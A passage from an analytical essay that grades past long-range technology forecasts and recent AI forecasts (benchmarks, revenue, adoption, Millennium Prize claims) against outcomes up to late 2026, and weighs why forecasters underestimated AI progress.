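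(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 29%.

The group looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. One of its new estimates keeps the old model and uses only the simulations that match the speed-up, which puts the median for a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. Because that model has just done badly, this estimate deserves less weight than its precision suggests. The simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

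In 2026, AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, but Metaculus's median for "weakly general AI", which requires a single system to pass several specific tests, has moved later, from 2027 to August 2028 as of late July 2026. The median can move later even if forecasters don't think progress has slowed. Suppose they always give the event the same chance of happening in any month, and the median is two years away. If a year passes without the event, the median will still be two years away, so its date will be a year later. Different people may also be forecasting now, or the earlier ones may doubt that anyone will run the required tests. Metaculus records every movement of the median but, unlike a change log, doesn't record the reasons for it.

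## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

Few AI forecasts are old enough to show how well people can predict ten years ahead, so the longest records come from forecasts of older technology. Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked how many had arrived. He asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1, a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, roughly "what were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

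Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed a fairly strict test. If seven experts thought an innovation had arrived as predicted (a rating of 2) and the eighth thought the forecast was simply wrong (a 4), the average would be 2.25 and the forecast would fail.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The experts rated forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers highest. They rated human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defense lowest. Albright attributes the success of the computer forecasts to the fact that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

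Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means chances from 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the 100 on the first list a chance above 83%. He considers them hugely overconfident, though he allows that they may have meant lower chances, such as 65 to 90%. Even then, at least 65 of the 100 should have come true.

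### Success rates from 14% to 76%

Later studies cover many more forecasters. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded about 300 technology forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended their method to subjects such as population and the economy, using 16 documents from 1964 to 2000. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements, giving partial credit to those that were partly right.

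| Study | Forecasts | Forecast range | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to 20 years | Event came close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Ten years or more | Same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 years | A working system existed by 2020 | 76% |

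"Close" means that the error was no more than 30% of the forecast range. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted robot scout vehicles for 2020, and the first working one appeared in 2005. The 30% rule allows a 25-year forecast an error of 7.5 years, so this forecast would fail because the vehicle came 15 years early. Kott and Perconti's graders would count it as right. Kott and Perconti also accepted a fully tested prototype from any country, even if no army used it. Their 76% therefore measures whether a technology existed, and this difference in definition probably explains much of the gap between the studies.

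Their set also contains contradictory forecasts. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, and another predicted no such guns on any ground or air platform. A planner in 2000 would have had to choose between them, and the average score doesn't show which to choose. The study doesn't count technologies that arrived but that no one in the sample had predicted, which Kott and Perconti consider its most serious limitation. Both men held senior posts at the US Army's research laboratory, so they had a professional interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending. They repeated the result as "76% or better" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025).

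The studies do agree that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for technologies that collect, process or disrupt information, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues found a similar advantage for forecasts about computers and robots, though they could not explain it from their data. Three sets of graders using different rules reached similar conclusions, so the difference is probably real. But it may partly reflect how much change each forecast predicted. In 1967, for example, businesses already used computers, while human hibernation had never been achieved.

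### Where the studies conflict

Mullins also compared methods of forecasting. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgment | 61 | 16% |

Her figures don't support her conclusion that every method beats an uninformed guess, which she estimates would succeed 21% of the time. After she removed extreme cases, ten of the 58 remaining expert forecasts had succeeded, or 17%. She tested whether experts did significantly *worse* than guessing, and 58 forecasts were too few to show that they did, but that isn't evidence that they did better.

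The ranking of methods is also less clear than it looks. All but one of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, so the bottom row mostly measures the accuracy of that one document. The numerical trend forecasts came from three documents, with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. Success rates varied at least as much between documents as between methods. It is still plausible that trends are more accurate than judgment, because Fye and colleagues also found numerical methods more accurate, as did the later comparison of energy costs.

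Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while numerical methods are best at predicting when. In Mullins's data, however, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 based on numerical trends. The expert forecasts came from so few documents that neither result is a good reason to drop experts or to rely on them.

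The two studies also disagree about whether longer-range forecasts succeed less often. In the earlier study, the success rate was about the same for forecasts up to five years ahead and six to ten years ahead, but fell sharply for longer ones. Mullins found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% from 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year forecast, so a steady success rate still means that errors, measured in years, grew with the length of the forecast.

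Both studies report that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Timing errors can only be measured for events that have happened, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's main analysis had not come true. If an event has not happened by its forecast date, it can only happen later than forecast, so leaving such events out understates any tendency to predict events too early.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

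None of these studies scores probabilities, but Tetlock's older data make this possible. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reports the results up to 2022.

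On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. The specialists also beat a baseline that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tetlock and his co-authors describe the exercise as small and rushed, and say they were surprised to find anything worth publishing. The nuclear result depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical test treated 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, although many share the same outcome, so the test overstates the strength of the evidence. The researchers also rescored the forecasts under alternative histories. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb and disappeared if there had been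 a nuclear war.

Anyone who forecasts over several ranges also has to add up risk correctly. If an event has a constant 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

People often underestimate how fast risks accumulate over time. A forecaster who puts a risk at 10% over five years and 15% over 25 years should have a reason to expect the yearly risk to fall.

Tetlock's main project covered shorter-range forecasts. He has written that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but his data show only a small decline, according to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), also by Muehlhauser. Experts were not very accurate even one to two years ahead, when their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. For forecasts mostly three to five years ahead, the gap was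 about 16 points. The share of the variation in outcomes that experts predicted fell from about 16% to 13%.

### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser looked for lessons in past long-range forecasts and found few, partly because the forecasts were vaguely worded. Gordon and Helmer's panel expected reliable weather forecasts in the 1970s or 1980s, but the study didn't define "reliable". The panel also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet could have met that description in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

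Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts. The verified ones had a success rate of 35%, but the rate for the whole set could be anywhere from 20% to 63%, depending on how the rest turned out. Muehlhauser also chose documents that looked careful and were written for serious readers, so careless forecasts are probably underrepresented.

He commissioned Mullins's study and advises against drawing major conclusions from it. The study treats nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, forecasters expected 55.2% of working-age Canadian women to be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was close, at 58.5%, but Mullins counted the forecast as a failure because the share had first reached 55% in 1985, five years early. Forecasts that something would not change, such as that fusion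 power would still be insignificant in 2000, could get a timing error of zero.

Most of the old forecasts also lack probabilities and a baseline, so their success rates are as hard to judge as the State of AI Report's. For example, Kott and Perconti compare their result with a study of 18 predictions about mental health care, of which 13 proved right after 30 years. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, and someone who knew the field in 1981 might have found most of the predictions obvious.

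These objections weaken the overall success rates more than comparisons within a study. Generous grading of every forecast raises the overall rate, but computing forecasts should still have a higher success rate than weapons forecasts unless they were vaguer or easier. A new study could check this by asking people who don't know the outcomes to rate the difficulty of old forecasts, though that would be hard to do for famous inventions.

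### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was more hopeful about futurists' records. After the consultancy Arb Research scored old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, Karnofsky concluded that the record looked fine. The argument for his view is that a writer who gets many specific, non-obvious predictions right must know something about the future, even if just as many of their predictions are wrong.

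People remember these writers partly because some of their predictions came true. Kott and Perconti mention that the press in 2014 praised Asimov's 1964 forecast as highly accurate, but they know of no count of its correct and incorrect predictions. A sample would have to include forgotten forecasters to measure how well such people do in general.

A harsher review took most of its futurists from a public list, which avoids selecting them for their successes, and found that all of them had poor records. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting accelerating progress, has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true. The reviewer checked a list that a supporter had cited for that figure and found that 7% of its predictions had come true. The gap is too large to be chance, so the two sides must have used very different standards, and neither percentage is much use without agreed criteria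 for deciding whether a prediction came true.

The review is more useful where it examines the reasoning behind forecasts. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and he expected the annual gain to exceed one year within a decade. American life expectancy was growing by about 0.2 years per year, so his forecast started from the wrong rate, which anyone could have checked at the time.

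The reviewer also found that the better forecasters knew their subjects in depth, while the worse ones applied one big idea to everything. This is plausible and fits the specialists' success on nuclear weapons. But the reviewer picked the better forecasters from memory, so the comparison has the selection problem that using a public list was meant to avoid.

### Probabilities without precedents

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability needs either a set of similar past events or a precise model, such as the one astronomers have for asteroid collisions. Neither exists for a catastrophe caused by AI, so the probabilities people give for it are personal judgments and can differ by orders of magnitude. Better records would not remove this objection.

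*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares long-range probabilities to opinion polls. It argues that a distant outcome depends on so many earlier events that accounting for them all feels futile. This goes too far as a general claim, because an overall result can be fairly predictable even when the events behind it are not. The price of solar panels, for example, depends on countless decisions, yet Farmer and Lafond could predict how fast forecast errors would grow.

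One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that graders can score a forecaster on many different events, even if each happens only once. For example, specialists gave better probabilities than other people on whether Pakistan would become a declared nuclear power, which could happen only once. But forecasters could compare Pakistan's weapons program with earlier ones. Human extinction has no earlier cases to learn from, so skill on questions like the Pakistan one is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

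Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make society more resilient whatever happens, which is sensible when those policies are cheap. For an expensive precaution, such as the labor ministry's retraining program, officials still have to judge whether the danger is likely enough to justify the cost. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise probability of extinction and to prefer plans that don't depend on one. It applies much less to forecasts of AI companies' revenue or the share of firms using AI, because there are past data for both and the outcomes will soon be known.

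### From computing in 1967 to AI

Albright recommends looking for technologies with sustained trends in capability and cost. AI's inputs, especially computing power, show such trends. Forecasts of those inputs may be about as reliable as the computing forecasts made in 1967, as long as money and electricity don't run short.

The successful computing forecasts were mostly about the spread of machines that already existed. Forecasts about whether machines would think or understand, which are closer to today's questions about AI, have been less accurate. Gordon and Helmer's forecast for 1984 included automatic translation, which didn't work well until long afterwards, and another forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters couldn't tell from the steady improvement of computers how much computing those abilities would take.

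Benchmarks and task horizons now let forecasters extend trends in capabilities as well as in hardware. This is an important advantage over forecasters in 1967, but these trends are short, and a forecast can depend heavily on the trend's starting year, as it did for METR's task horizons.

Past forecasts give even less reason for confidence about social effects. Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate of Mullins's six fields, at 18%, though more than half came from games and scenarios, which did poorly in general. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored whether armies would adopt the technologies they graded. A labor ministry can therefore reasonably trust a forecast of AI companies' computing power in 2032 more than a forecast of their models' abilities, and should allow the widest range when forecasting the number of clerical jobs.

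## How forecasts of AI made since 2021 have turned out

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best score was then 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two covered video recognition and the recognition of images altered to fool the model.

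*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. Forecasters had expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% by June 30, 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, about what they had predicted for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was about 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on video and somewhat slower on altered images.

The forecast for the best score on MATH was 12.7%. On the day the question closed, a model called Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50%, so the forecast was far too low, though it would have been too high a day earlier. The forecasters' real mistake was to give almost no probability to a jump of that size.

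Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but doesn't explain the MATH miss. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the result would very likely have been outside his range anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which could enter any range. The score AI reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

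Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and that the MMLU score was slightly above his median for that benchmark. Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt, while Hypermind again missed badly on MMLU. Sarma and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. This is true of the first round, but some forecasters did well in the second, having just seen a large surprise.

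Secrecy also caused some of the surprise. One Hypermind participant did not forecast on the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred.

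| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, another language benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, the figures are presumably the chances that forecasters gave of AI scoring at least as high as it did. A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on many such questions, not 100%, so the averages are better than they look. The experts were too cautious, but three benchmarks that tend to rise together can't show that they were badly calibrated. The superforecasters' figures are harder to defend.

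By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology, so their better AI forecasts may reflect optimism about their own fields as much as knowledge. Across all the resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

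Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. Individual participants did not beat even a forecast of "no change", though that forecast would have been terrible for MATH. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-range risks.

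An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress had also underestimated benchmark scores, even though the tournament offered cash prizes.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually bullish. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the starting scores below include o3's results. The figures come from Epoch AI's analysis.

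| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
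| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, though the one for FrontierMath was partly luck. People who answered before the o3 announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. On Cybench, some respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

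About a third of the respondents also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the result. On the five benchmarks, about 80% of these ranges did, matching their stated confidence, but on revenue only 58% did.

That success may not extend to forecasts made further ahead. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) describes asking readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI in later years. One question, due to be resolved in 2027, was how AI would rank in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that any result would fall outside at least half of them, so Carlini could show the group was overconfident without waiting for 2027.

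The revenue error has two parts of about equal size. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With year-end figures, the three companies' total would have been about $6.4 billion, and the same multiple would have produced a forecast of $22 billion. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold. Ajeya Cotra came third in the whole survey despite forecasting only $17 billion. She explains at Planned Obsolescence that she first suspected she had misread the question, then realized she had multiplied the survey's starting figure by too low a growth rate.

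Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, although three related decisions by one company are weak evidence of skill. The weapons question accounts for most of that score. Many respondents had doubted that AI could invent new threats, but the rating could also rise if AI gave useful help to people with basic training. The fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category.

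### LEAP's first results and Todd's comparison

LEAP's organizers do not seem to have published a full accuracy report yet, but AI has already progressed faster than several of the panel's forecasts predicted. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

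This was an embarrassing miss, but a reader of the announcement pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two correct answers and 33% is five. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one. Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

Todd's article of October 2026 compares forecasts by AI researchers, superforecasters, company executives, the public and himself. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that executives were slightly too optimistic. He joined LEAP in August 2025. For two of his own five formal forecasts, the outcome fell outside his range because progress was faster than he had allowed for.

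One of the largest errors was on FrontierMath. LEAP's median expert expected a best score of 75% by 2030, and Todd expected 97% by then. The best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June, so part of the rise may come from better answer keys, but corrections alone can't explain a rise from 40% to 94%.

Forecasts of research mathematics may have been even further off. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts, who were asked an easier question, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to solve one, by 2040.

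In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Nobody has formally validated the result, and Todd expects that validation could take several years, so the question shouldn't count as settled. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. If even a modest share of those solutions are correct, the forecast of 2054 was much too late. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, but one success is weak evidence of skill when so many people make bold predictions.

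Forecasters also seem to have underestimated how much people would use AI at work by the end of 2025, but they may have overestimated how fast that use would grow. Todd reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work by then, and the figure was 5.7%. LEAP's panelists had seen a starting figure of 2%, which researchers later revised to 4.1%. If all these numbers come from the same series, the panelists expected use to double, and it grew by about 40%.

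A comparison made in October 2026 is also biased towards finding that forecasts were too low, because many of them were for the end of 2026 or later. A forecast that AI has already passed was clearly too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until its deadline. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may turn out too high, but he can't score it until the year ends. AI Digest's survey doesn't have this problem because the deadlines for all its questions have passed. Five of its seven numerical forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly.

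Cotra's next set of forecasts resolves on December 31, 2026. Her median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, about 3.6 times the 2025 figure, and her 80th percentile was $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so her median will probably be too low again.

### The errors by subject

The table takes one forecast from the records above for each subject.

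| Subject | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 (LEAP experts) | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| Revenue | $16 billion for three companies at the end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Adoption | AI assists with 4% of work at the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Level too low, growth probably too high |
| Employment | No large effect by 2026 (most forecasters) | None so far | About right |
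| Economic growth | No large effect by 2026 (most forecasters) | None so far | About right |
| Politics and public opinion | 2% of Americans call technology the top problem (AI Digest) | About 0.6% | Too high |

The rows rest on different amounts of evidence. The benchmark row covers many forecasts by several groups, while the last row covers a single poll question. State of AI Report's *Predictions* adds a little more evidence on politics. It grades the report's own forecasts from 2018 to 2024 and finds that they did better on technology and AI companies than on investors' deals and governments. The predictions about products, adoption and company behavior scored 75%, counting partly right ones as half.

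Even the benchmark results are fewer independent tests than they seem. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's experiment and the 2022 tournament, and FrontierMath appears in both AI Digest's survey and LEAP. The results also all depend on the same few companies, so a burst of progress in 2024 and 2025 would have made nearly every recent benchmark forecast too low at once.

### Why the forecasts were too low

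Todd's early errors came partly from forecasting a pace between the old, slower trend and the new one. That doesn't explain the miss on MATH in 2021, because the benchmark was new and had no older trend, and it only partly explains the misses on 2025 revenue. Many respondents extended growth of two- to threefold a year, and Cotra had heard that threefold to fourfold was typical. Even fourfold growth from the correct starting figure gives only $26 billion. Those forecasters needed to predict an acceleration, which is harder than accepting one that has already happened.

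The 2021 forecasts for MATH allow a rough test of his other explanation, that he had thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. The forecasters expected the score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year, an increase of 0.7 on the logit scale, and then to a little over 50% three years later, a further increase of about 0.6 a year. Their forecast was therefore already close to a straight line in logits. The real score rose by 2.6 logits in the first year, about four times as much as they had predicted, so their error was in the speed of progress rather than the kind of curve.

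Straight-line extrapolation also can't explain LEAP's forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. The best score rose from 2% to 41% between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and at that rate it would pass 75% during 2026. The panelists answered before they could see all of that rise, but they must still have expected progress to slow sharply.

A third possibility is that forecasters rely on base rates from fields that change more slowly. The 2022 tournament supports this, because the superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and green technology, which hurt their accuracy on AI and helped it on green technology. Relying on such base rates would also explain why people whose skill comes from forecasting world politics, where the status quo usually lasts, did worst on AI benchmarks.

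A better choice of past cases might have helped. In the discussion of Steinhardt's first results, one reader suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their publication. On one called LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly what happened on MATH. The reader admitted to finding this example in hindsight, after seeing the MATH result, so it doesn't show that such jumps were typical, but the precedent would have justified a much wider range.

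Of the three explanations, slow base rates fit the most evidence. Outdated starting figures deserve more attention than they usually get, because they account for about half of the 2025 revenue error and perhaps all of the adoption error, and because they are much easier to fix than a forecaster's worldview.

### Missed dates and chosen benchmarks

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win olympiad gold had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of how often executives are right.

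The fourth miss was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The last was a prediction in March 2025 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* puts AI's actual share at about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that companies put into use.

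Todd thinks executives' predictions are still useful if the reader assumes that something promised in six months will take six to 18 months. For Amodei's prediction, that would move the latest date to September 2026, and whether it came true by then depends on whose code is counted. The rule seems to work better for predictions about AI's capabilities than about its use. Executives see unreleased models, which helps them predict capabilities, but they may know much less about how quickly their customers will change the way they work.

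Another objection is that benchmarks exaggerate progress. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals, not unseen tests, so a score can rise from near zero to near 100% in 18 months without AI improving that fast at everything. Progress on Steinhardt's altered images, for example, was slower than forecast. Underestimated scores therefore don't prove that people underestimated AI in general. That doesn't excuse the forecasts themselves, because the questions were about the scores, and forecasters could have allowed for companies' efforts to raise them. Some of AI Digest's respondents did allow for this on SWE-bench Verified, and their forecasts were too high.

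A 2016 survey covered a wider range of tasks, asking 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing high school essays to folding laundry. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers and judged them "just right" overall, which the MATH results alone would not have suggested. But that judgment covers only the first six years, and most of the large errors described here came later.

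The effects of AI on society have been small so far, as most forecasters expected. Todd had written that the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and he counts this as correct. It was a fairly easy forecast, since predicting no change would have been just as accurate. Some forecasters expected little effect because they thought AI would remain weak, and others because they thought firms would be slow to use it. The first group was wrong about AI, but both groups score the same on employment and growth.
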